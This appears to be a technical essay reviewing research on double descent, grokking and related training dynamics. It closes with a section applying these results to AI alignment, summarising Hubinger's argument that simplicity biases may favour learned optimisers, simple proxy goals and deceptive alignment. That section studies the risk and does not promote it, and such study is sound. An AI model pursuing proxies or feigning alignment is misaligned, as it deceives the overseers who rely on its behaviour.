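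In their cleanest experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained a very simple kind of network on 10,000 handwritten digits. The network turns an image into a list of features, each a wave-like function with a randomly chosen frequency, and training sets only the weight of each feature. With few features, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve. At 10,000 features, one for each image, the model could only just fit its training data and could not recognise new digits. With more features, test error fell again, eventually below that of the best small model.

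Every model beyond 10,000 features fits the training data perfectly, so training error can't explain why some do better than others. The models differ in the function they fit to the data. When there are more features than images, infinitely many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues took the one with the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A small norm tends to mean a smooth function. The norm was largest at the threshold and shrank as they added features. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, the norm was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the larger model's curve was visibly smoother.

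They also found a peak in ordinary neural networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits. With ten classes, the threshold was 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. But the training procedure also changed at that point. Below the threshold, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, so that training error would fall steadily with size, while networks above it started from random weights.

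When every network started from random values, the peak shrank. At the threshold, the squared test loss was about 0.35 instead of 0.55, and accuracy was about 85% instead of 80%. Belkin and colleagues considered the remaining double descent "clearly discernible", but the results also varied more from run to run, so the bump could have been noise. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) suggests that the second descent on the digits may be an artefact, because it begins exactly where the starting values change. In the same work, networks trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, still showed double descent even though they all started from random values, so weight reuse can't be the general explanation.

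### Effective model complexity

Much stronger evidence for modern networks came from Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*. They doubted that the number of parameters was the right thing to count. Whether a network can fit its training data also depends on how long it trains, how messy the labels are and what the optimiser does. So they defined the *effective model complexity* of a whole training procedure $T$ as the largest number of examples it can fit:

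$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T) = \max\big\{\, n \;\big|\; \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}\big[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))\big] \le \varepsilon \,\big\}$$

Here $S$ is a training set of $n$ examples from the source $D$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest training error that still counts as a fit, which they set to 0.1. A procedure that can fit 20,000 photographs but no more has an effective complexity of 20,000. They hypothesise that raising effective complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise test error when the two are about equal. Longer training also increases effective complexity, so they extended the idea to double descent over training time.

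This is a weak explanation, because Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$ or to say how wide the critical region is, and inside that region the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall. It does predict, however, that anything that makes the training data harder to fit should push the peak towards larger models. They confirmed this for wrong labels, for larger training sets, and for *data augmentation*, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images.

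They trained three families of network: ResNet18s (a standard design for image recognition) of varying width, plain five-layer convolutional networks, and transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformers learned to translate German into English and English into French. In many of the image experiments they added *label noise*, giving up to 20% of the images a random wrong label that stayed the same throughout training.

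When ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with clean labels, test error levelled off around the threshold. This plateau grew into a peak as label noise increased. But a peak appeared without added noise on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and in the translation experiments. OpenAI, where Nakkiran interned for part of the work, describes the peak without label noise as "smaller and easy to miss".

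Nakkiran and colleagues think label noise is a stand-in for any mismatch between the model and the data. Suppose the wrong labels came from a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn. A perfect classifier could get every label right, since none would be random, but the network could predict the wrong labels no better than random ones, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect the same peak.

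### When more data hurts

Extra training data lowers the curve of test error against model size overall, but it also moves the peak to the right, because fitting more examples takes a larger model. A model just to the right of the old peak can therefore have higher test error when trained on more data.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation transformers of many sizes on either 4,000 or 18,000 samples, and at some intermediate sizes the models trained on 4.5 times more data had higher test loss. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects of adding data cancelled out over a range of sizes, so four times as much data brought no improvement. Models well away from the threshold benefited from more data as usual.

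### A regression by hand

Suppose a label is simply the sum of two inputs, so the true weights are $(1, 1)$. The first training point has inputs $(-1, 3)$. Its label should be 2, but an error of measurement makes it 3. The second has inputs $(0, 1)$ and should have the label 1, but the recorded label is 0. A model with two weights that fits both points has to satisfy

$$-w_1 + 3w_2 = 3, \qquad w_2 = 0,$$

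and the only solution is $(-3, 0)$. Its squared distance from the truth is $(-3-1)^2 + (0-1)^2 = 17$. This is also the model's average squared error on new points, measured against the true values, if the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

Now remove the second point. Every pair of weights on the line $-w_1 + 3w_2 = 3$ fits the one that remains. Gradient descent starting from zero only ever moves the weights along the direction of the data, $(-1, 3)$, so it ends at the multiple of $(-1, 3)$ that fits. That is $(-0.3, 0.9)$, which is also the fit with the smallest norm, and its squared error is $1.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.7$. Removing half of the data has made the model ten times better. (It is still not a good model, since one that always answered zero would score 2.)

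The second point raises the error only because the labels are noisy. With correct labels, it would have cut the error from 1.6 to zero. Neither point measures $w_1$ directly, so the model calculates it as $3w_2 - 3$. The noise in the second label makes $w_2$ wrong by 1, which makes $w_1$ wrong by 3, and the noise in the first label adds another 1 to the error in $w_1$.

Spare parameters let a model fit wrong labels with less distortion of the useful weights. Suppose we keep both points and add a third input, unrelated to the label, that happens to be 0 for the first point and 1 for the second. The true weights are now $(1, 1, 0)$, and many settings fit both points. The setting with the smallest norm uses the third weight to fit part of the error in the wrong label, so $w_1$ need not fall to $-3$ and $w_2$ need not fall to zero. More data also helps, once no setting of two weights can fit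 all of it and the model has to compromise.

| Training data and model | Fit | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First point, two weights | (−0.3, 0.9) | 1.7 |
| Both points, two weights | (−3, 0) | 17 |
| Both points, three weights | (−0.55, 0.82, −0.82) | 3.1 |
| Both points and (1, 0) with the correct label 1, two weights | (0.64, 1.09) | 0.14 |

If the label of the extra point in the last row were also wrong by 1, the error would be 0.43 or 1.65, depending on the direction of the mistake.

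The preference for small weights is the same in every row, but it has no effect in the second row because only one setting fits. Nakkiran and colleagues have the same intuition about deep networks. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it to fit slightly wrong labels wrecks its overall structure. A larger network has many possible fits, and gradient descent finds a good one, though they leave how it does so as an open problem.

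### Three conditions for a peak

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, work out the general case for linear regression. The part of the prediction error that causes the peak is

$$\sum_{r} \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,(x_{\text{test}}\cdot v_r)\,(u_r\cdot E)$$

The sum runs over the separate directions in which the training inputs vary. The singular value $\sigma_r$ measures how much they vary along direction $v_r$. The second factor is how far the new point extends in that direction. The third factor, $u_r\cdot E$, is the part of the errors $E$ that affects this direction, where $E$ lists the errors that even the best linear model would make on the training labels. The sum becomes very large when the training inputs vary only slightly in some direction, the errors line up with that direction, and the new point extends far along it.

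In the example worked by hand, the two singular values are about 3.30 and 0.30, and the direction with the smaller value accounts for 16.96 of the total squared error of 17. Adding either the third input or the third point raises the smaller value to 1.

Weak directions are most likely at the threshold because of how the training points are spread, which has little to do with learning. Each of the first few points adds a new direction. When there are nearly as many points as inputs, only one direction is left, and the next point is unlikely to extend far along it. If there are more points than that, the later ones add variation along any weak direction. With fewer points, the data don't vary at all along the unexplored directions, so the smallest-norm fit ignores them. Ignoring a direction also causes error, because the model learns nothing about it, and this accounts for 1.6 of the 1.7 in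 the first row of the table.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the account on public data about life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes. Test error spiked at the threshold in all three datasets. The spike disappeared when they removed any one of the account's three conditions, for example by deleting the small singular values or by keeping new points within the directions that the training data covered. The account fully explains the spike in linear models, but it applies to deep networks only by analogy, because deep networks also learn their own features.

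### What is on the horizontal axis?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that in the models outside deep learning, the second descent comes from a switch in how the experimenter adds parameters. In the clearest example, decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it fitted the data, then averaged more and more full-grown trees. Adding only leaves or only trees gives an ordinary test error curve with at most one dip. Only combining the two produces double descent, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

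Linear regression is harder to explain, since the experimenter seems to add features in the same way throughout. But Curth and colleagues prove that with $n$ training points and more than $n$ features, the smallest-norm fit is the same as the result of a two-step procedure. The first step condenses the features into $n$ combinations without using the labels, and the second fits $n$ weights to those combinations. Adding features beyond the $n$th therefore improves the combinations without increasing the number of fitted weights. By varying the two steps separately, they produced curves with several peaks, in places unrelated to the threshold.

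They also propose counting *effective parameters*, based on how widely a prediction averages over the training labels. A model that averages the five nearest of 1,000 training examples has $1000/5 = 200$ effective parameters. When test error is plotted against the number of effective parameters used on unseen inputs, the double descent curves become U-shaped again. They left the question open for deep networks, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports that the number of effective parameters used on new images also declines past the threshold in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

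*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* objects that some measures rule out double descent by construction, and finds that the effect is real for random features and forests. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as complexity, but both sides accept the substantive point that a model with more parameters can behave more simply. Someone choosing a network's width will still see the peak in test error, even if plotting the error against a better measure of complexity would remove it.

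Wilson (2025) goes further in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that double descent is neither puzzling nor special to neural networks, and traces descriptions of it back to 1989. Wilson explains it by a *soft inductive bias*, meaning that the model can represent almost anything, but training favours the simple fits among those that agree with the data. For example, a polynomial with terms up to $x^{15}$ and a penalty that grows with the power uses the high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's tests, it matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial on small and large datasets.

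Adding parameters to a network can strengthen this preference. Wilson argues that simple fits tend to lie in flat regions, where the parameters can change somewhat without raising the loss, and that these regions fill a larger share of parameter space in larger networks. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until the loss was low. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

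To measure flatness he uses *effective dimensionality*, which *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) had put forward as an explanation of double descent. It is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions and $\alpha$ sets what counts as sharp. In deep networks with almost no training loss, a lower value goes with better results on new data. Curth and colleagues reply that in linear regression it does not fall past the threshold. The hand example is on their side. With $\alpha = 1$ and the squared singular values as the $\lambda_i$, adding the third input raises effective dimensionality from 1.0 to 1.4, although the error drops from 17 to 3.1. Wilson does show a linear model in which it falls, so the answer seems to depend on the set-up. The general idea of a preference among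 fits survives this better than the particular measure.

### Early stopping and regularisation

Belkin and colleagues suggest that people overlooked double descent for so long partly because it is hidden by good practices such as *early stopping*, which means halting training once error on held-out data stops improving. A network that stops early usually does so before it fits the noise, and most of the peaks that Nakkiran and colleagues found disappear under early stopping. They report one exception, ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where the peak remained even when each network stopped at its best point. They never saw more data hurt performance under ideal early stopping.

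*Regularisation* is any pressure towards simpler models, such as *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. In the hand example, adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss changes the fit to both points from $(-3, 0)$ to $(-0.46, 0.69)$ and reduces the error from 17 to 2.2. The effect depends on the amount of regularisation, however. Nakkiran and colleagues still found double descent in some networks with a little weight decay. They also found double descent in test error when they kept the network size fixed and varied the strength of the weight decay.

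### Large language models

Developers usually train language models on far more text than the models could memorise. A common rule is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which leaves the model well short of the threshold. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests early stopping and the effects of gradient descent as possible reasons. To look for a peak, researchers have to limit the amount of text and train on it repeatedly.

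Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models of different sizes on 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the text for each size. When they also tuned weight decay, the best values for the larger models were about 30 times higher, and the loss fell steadily as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This is what theory predicts for regression, where optimal regularisation removes the peak.

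At a much smaller scale, Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, trained language models on about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare. In models that predict one token at a time, a peak in test loss appeared only after 21 passes through the text, and it vanished with early stopping. Past the peak, test loss stayed high, without a pronounced second descent. They suggest that the second descent seen in image recognition may not apply to language. That seems premature, because they used one tiny dataset and a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues' results suggest was far too weak for such oversized models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that learn to restore corrupted text, reports a plain U-shaped curve in model size for most runs and double descent in a minority.

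The rising part of the curve is much better documented. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compares eight sizes of model trained on the same billion tokens. The 127-million-parameter model did best after about 15 passes and the 2-billion-parameter model after fewer than four, and the larger models then deteriorated faster. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise finds that repetition does more harm the larger the model is relative to its supply of fresh text, and that each further pass does more harm than the one before.

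*Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) mentions early studies that repeated only a small fraction of the training text and observed double descent. A model may be barely able to memorise the repeated passages while the rest of the text is far too large for it to fit.

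## Why can a network generalise badly first and well later?

A proxy-aligned phase would occur within one model as it trains, so its closest parallel is test error that rises and then falls during a single training run. Researchers have found two patterns of this kind. In epoch-wise double descent, a network's test error rises for a while around the time it fits its training data, then falls (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does little better than guessing on new data for a long time, and then learns the general rule. Both seem to happen because networks learn some things faster than others, but the later solution replaces the earlier one for different reasons in each.

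### Double descent during training

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 20% of the labels wrong. In the largest networks, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and fell again. Medium-sized networks could only just fit the data by the end, and their test error fell and then rose, so stopping early would have been best. The smallest networks never came close to fitting the data, and their test error kept falling. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, test error was lower at the end than at its first minimum, so stopping at the first sign of overfitting would have produced a worse network.

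"Deep Double Descent" proposes that longer training raises effective model complexity until a large network crosses the interpolation threshold, which fits the differences between model sizes. But in the paper's summary of results, no run with clean labels shows double descent over training time, not even the ResNets on CIFAR-100 and the translation transformers, which did show it across model sizes. So training for longer can't be quite the same as using a larger model.

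*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a similar dependence on size in convolutional networks trained with 20% wrong labels. Only networks past the threshold had a second descent. The sensitivity of their outputs to small changes in the input also rose and fell.

### Features learned at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, reject the explanation based on complexity. Variance typically rises and then falls as model size increases, but in the convolutional network they examined, it rose throughout training. They argue that the test error curve is the sum of several ordinary U-shaped curves with minima at different times.

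They derive this for linear regression with many more examples than inputs. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, each input feature $i$ contributes approximately

$$U_i(t) = \sigma_i^2 w_i^2\,(1-\eta_i\sigma_i^2)^{2t} + \frac{s^2}{n}\Big(1-(1-\eta_i\sigma_i^2)^{t}\Big)^2$$

to the test error. Here $w_i$ is the feature's true weight, $\sigma_i$ is how much the feature varies, $\eta_i$ is the step size, $s^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels and $n$ is the number of examples. The first term is the part of the signal that the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks. The second is the noise that the model has fitted through this feature, and it grows. Both change faster when $\eta_i\sigma_i^2$ is larger.

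One of their examples has two features that matter equally, each contributing 2.25 at the start. The second varies less, so gradient descent learns it about 44 times more slowly. If the noise term $s^2/n$ is 1.5, a high value that makes the effect easy to see, the errors are:

| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 2.15 | 3.06 |
| 70 | 1.42 | 1.93 | 3.35 |
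| 814 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |

By step 70 the model is fitting noise through the fast feature and has not yet learned enough of the slow one to compensate. After step 814 the slow feature overfits too, and the total climbs towards 3. If the slow feature's step size were 44 times larger, both curves would reach their lowest point at step 18, and the total would fall to 1.80 without peaking first.

Heckel and Yilmaz made the equivalent change in two deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. The last layer of a five-layer convolutional network was learning faster than the others, and the later layers of a ResNet-18 were learning faster than the earlier ones. Lowering the learning rates of the fast layers removed the peak in both networks and reduced their best test error. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between curves, because changing the supposed cause removed the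 effect. It also means that the period of poor generalisation depends on the learning rates, and that a network can reach a good solution without going through it.

*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion using methods from statistical physics. In its linear model, slow features start to fit while fast ones overfit. The paper also derives that stopping after $t$ steps is roughly like training to completion with extra weight decay, a penalty on large weights, proportional to $1/(\eta t)$. This penalty fades as training continues, which lets the model learn weaker and weaker features.

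They compared these predictions with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels. With strong weight decay, the network learned the fast features without overfitting. With moderate weight decay, its test error followed a U-shaped curve, which they attribute to weight decay preventing the network from learning the slow features. The second descent appeared only with weak weight decay. The match with the theory is qualitative, but it suggests that regularisation can remove the late improvement as well as the peak.

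### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 is 3. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they had to learn how the numbers were related from the equations alone.

The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, using half of the table as training data. The transformer got almost all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to get almost everything right. Its loss on these held-out equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000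 and then fell, so the run also shows double descent in the loss.

The delay depends on the amount of training data. Grokking typically occurred when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise in the time allowed. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more closely together. In one task, with 25–30% of the table available for training, removing a further 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. On some tasks, the network did not generalise at all. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it only memorised the training data within its training budget, even with 95% of the table.

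### Inside the network during the plateau

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and worked out the algorithm it had learned.

The network turns each number into an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrapping around takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. To add $a$ and $b$, the network scores each possible answer $c$ using terms of the form

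$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

which equal 1 when $c$ is correct. A single frequency $k$ would not be enough. With $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the same wrong answer scores only 1.4 out of 5.

When the researchers removed any one of these frequencies from the network's output, its loss rose considerably. When they removed everything else, its loss fell by 70%. They could then go back to earlier versions of the network and test how well each did with only the five frequencies, or with everything except them. Training turned out to have three phases:

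| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | The network memorises pairs and makes no use of the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | High | The rotation algorithm gradually takes over on the training pairs |
| 9,400–14,000 | Flat | Drops suddenly | Weight decay removes what remains of the memorised answers |

The general algorithm was therefore in place well before test performance improved, and the sudden improvement came at the end of a gradual change inside the network. The two losses showed no sign of this change for 8,000 epochs.

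The researchers had to know the finished algorithm before they could look for its early stages, and they could not predict when the change would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of such progress measures so far. It notes that researchers typically derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

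### How weight decay favours the general rule

Gradient descent can change a network that already gets every training example right. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on two circuits, one that memorises and one that applies the general rule.

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss depends on the probability of the right answer, which never reaches 1, so gradient descent keeps pushing that answer's score up even when training accuracy is perfect. Higher scores require larger weights, which weight decay penalises, and training settles where the two pressures balance. If both circuits give the right answer on the training data, relying more on the one that produces the same score with smaller weights can lower the total loss. Varma and colleagues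 call that circuit more *efficient*.

Suppose that each point of score requires three units of squared weights in the memorising circuit and one unit in the general circuit, and that the memorising circuit adds its points to a wrong answer for any new example.

| Points from memorising | Points from the rule | Score on a training example | Squared weights | Right answer's lead on a new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
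| 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 24 | −4 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 18 | +2 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | +10 |

Each row has smaller weights than the one above it and does equally well on the training data, so weight decay moves the network from the top row towards the bottom. The answer on new examples changes from wrong to right between the second and third rows. A steady shift from one circuit to the other can therefore produce a sudden jump in test accuracy.

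This doesn't explain why the network memorises first. In a simulation, Varma and colleagues made the strength of each circuit the product of two numbers. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to the size of the other, so a circuit whose numbers both start small grows slowly. The informal argument for why proxies come first relied on the same effect. Generalisation came without delay when the two circuits were equally quick to learn, and the general circuit never took over when it was the less efficient of the two. Varma and colleagues leave open why general circuits develop more slowly in real networks.

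### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new example, whereas a circuit that has learned the rule does not. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size.

Varma and colleagues first checked the premise. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

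They then predicted that a network would lose the rule if they removed enough of its training examples. They trained networks on every pair until test accuracy reached 100%, then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell sharply to nearly zero, and the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. They call this *ungrokking*. Networks often lose old skills when trained on new material, but these networks lost the rule while training only on examples from the original set.

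Near the critical size, the theory allows an even mixture of the two circuits. To look for one, Varma and colleagues ran 200 training runs on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six ended with middling test accuracy (83% in the run they show), which they call *semi-grokking*. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Although six in 200 is a small share, few theories of how networks generalise have predicted new behaviour that researchers then observed.

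The main gap in the theory is that it relies on weight decay, which the million-step run that made grokking famous did not use. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a bias similar to that of weight decay, which would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

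Other researchers have produced or removed the delay by different means. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, mainly by controlling the size of the initial weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that involves no neural network. They also induced it on arithmetic by adding irrelevant inputs. Competition between two circuits therefore can't be the whole explanation.

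Such a clear switch is also unlikely in most realistic tasks. Varma and colleagues point out that it requires one slow, efficient group of circuits and one fast, inefficient group, with nothing in between. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, which probably cover a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

### Are grokking and double descent the same thing?

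Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that the two phenomena are instances of the same learning dynamics. In their account, a network learns three types of pattern: quick heuristics that generalise well, slightly slower patterns that overfit, and slow patterns that generalise well and that training eventually favours. In double descent the heuristics work fairly well, so test error falls early, rises as the network overfits, and then falls again. In grokking the heuristics are nearly useless, so test error barely improves before the network overfits.

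They represent the share of training examples that pattern $i$ gets right at time $t$ by an S-shaped curve,

$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(t-b_i)}},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the most it can ever get right, $\alpha_i$ is how fast it develops and $b_i$ is when. Changing only the values of $\gamma_i$ for the heuristics and the slow patterns turns a double descent curve into a grokking curve. With this many adjustable numbers, though, reproducing the two curves isn't a demanding test.

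Their experiments are more persuasive. If model size has much the same effect as training time, grokking should also appear as models get larger. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss fell, rose around the point where the models could fit the training data, and then fell again. They also found the missing heuristic in the original grokking task. The network quickly learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly lifts test accuracy above chance. Memorisation then pushes accuracy on the other equations below chance.

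Weight decay is a difficulty for this account, because it speeds up grokking but, in the experiments of Pezeshki and colleagues, could stop a network from learning slow features. Davies and colleagues speculate that in grokking it hinders memorisation. Circuit efficiency suggests more generally that weight decay helps a slow solution if it needs smaller weights than the quick one, and hinders it if it needs larger weights. The general rule in modular addition needs smaller weights. The slow feature in the regression example needs larger ones, since its true weight is 10 and the fast feature's is 1.5.

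The two cases also differ in what happens to the early solution. In the regression example, the model keeps the fast feature and adds the slow one, whereas in modular addition the general circuit replaces the memorising one. A test error curve that falls, rises and falls again is compatible with either outcome.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* also links grokking to double descent, by counting the effective parameters a network uses on training examples and on new ones. In two examples of grokking, the counts moved apart as test error improved after training performance was already perfect. The same happens in double descent past the interpolation threshold. This suggests that in grokking a network moves, during training, into a state where overfitting does little harm.

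### From stored examples to stored features

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studies toy models small enough to show the two kinds of solution in a drawing. Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, nearly all of them zero. The network had to compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct it.

The network represented each input with just two numbers, so the researchers could plot its representations on a plane. With a small training set, it gave each example its own direction, spaced evenly like the corners of a polygon. With a large one, it gave directions to five of the features, arranged in a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. At intermediate sizes, the arrangement was messy and average test loss peaked. All the labels were correct, and the unavoidable error came from compressing 10,000 features into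 two numbers.

The researchers varied the dataset size here and gave every network the same 50,000 updates. They therefore found two kinds of solution with a region of poor generalisation between them, but didn't show any one network moving from the first kind to the second.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the pattern, though in his models the general features appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and nobody could explain the difference. He also found that networks learned the features once each had appeared about ten times in the data, and that changing the weight decay did not affect this threshold. This fits the ungrokking results, where the amount of data also determined which solution the network learned. In another experiment, he included one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, and the network stored it alongside four general features, where a fifth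 would normally have been, which shows that a single network can memorise some things while generalising about others.

### Grokking in language-model pre-training

Developers usually train a language model on most of its text only once, so it has little opportunity to memorise everything first and generalise later. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar pattern in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only some of them for each input.

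They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each saved version of the model to follow instructions, then tested it on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects. They found that the model memorised different groups of text at different times, and that accuracy on the most closely related questions jumped some time afterwards, with no single moment at which the whole model grokked. The delay was longer for groups that it memorised later.

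This is weaker evidence of grokking than the arithmetic experiments provide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model can have a low loss on text it has not yet reached in training, and "memorised" describes that poorly. Predicting text and answering questions are also different tasks, so the delay may only mean that answering questions is harder. Some of the suddenness comes from the researchers' decision to group the questions by when the model began to answer them reliably.

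Their observations of the experts are more informative. After the loss on a group of texts levelled off, those texts' routes through the experts kept growing more similar. As in modular addition, the network was still reorganising after its training loss stopped changing.

### Generalisation that collapses again

Most grokking experiments end soon after the network generalises, but in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on a small set of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 steps, peaked at around a million, and then collapsed, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They found a similar collapse in a small transformer trained on modular addition, and call the effect *anti-grokking*.

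They describe accuracy as falling back to chance, but in the digit experiment it fell to about 50%, well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The network had lost much, but not all, of its ability to generalise.

In anti-grokking, unlike in ungrokking, the training data stay the same throughout. The theory of circuit efficiency did not predict anti-grokking, and it does not apply directly to the run with digits because it assumes weight decay. When Prakash and Martin added weight decay to that network, accuracy fell less. Varma and colleagues mention a similar result in transformers that can learn from examples in their input. The transformers trained with weight decay kept this ability, while those trained without weight decay later came to rely on information stored in their weights instead.

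During the collapse, Prakash and Martin found growing numbers of what they call correlation traps. To find them, they shuffled all the weights in a layer, which should destroy any structure, and checked whether an unusually strong pattern remained. In the digit network, they linked particular traps to the memorisation of individual training examples. The test needs no data, so in principle it could warn of a collapse that training accuracy would not show.

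So far, the evidence for anti-grokking comes from these two small networks and the same researchers' earlier report, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025). Other experiments may have been too short to find it. The grokking runs in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), for example, stopped at 50,000 steps, well before the point at which the digit network first showed signs of collapse.

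## Does double descent suggest that proxies give way to the base objective?

In both double descent and grokking, a network can keep improving after it has fitted its training data. This might give hope that further training will turn a proxy-aligned model into a robustly aligned one. Evan Hubinger, who brought double descent into the discussion of learned optimisers, drew a less hopeful conclusion from it. He argued that training favours simple models, and that these are more likely to be optimisers and to pursue simple proxies.

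### Hubinger's two posts

Hubinger published *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* on the AI Alignment Forum in December 2019, as soon as Nakkiran and colleagues released their results. He starts from the idea that very few models are available to gradient descent at the interpolation threshold and many are available beyond it. He takes the improvement past the threshold as strong evidence that modern machine learning depends on inductive biases towards simplicity and speed.

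He then applies this to learned optimisers, arguing that a bias towards simplicity should favour models that search, because a search procedure is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. The same bias, which in his account produces the second descent, should favour proxies that are simpler or faster to compute than the base objective. He adds that it could encourage deceptive alignment, citing theoretical arguments that the shortest program or smallest circuit for a task might be a dangerous one.

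Twelve days later, Hubinger wrote a follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around*, because Rohin Shah had asked him at a conference why double descent mattered so much. In it he argues that inductive biases still matter in large models. Some people had inferred the opposite from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, the plausibility of each hypothesis before any data arrive, and updates it by the *likelihood*, the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data. With enough data, the likelihood outweighs the prior, so inductive biases, which act like a prior, seemed likely to stop mattering as machine learning grew. Hubinger replies that past the threshold every model already fits the data, so any further improvement must come from the prior.

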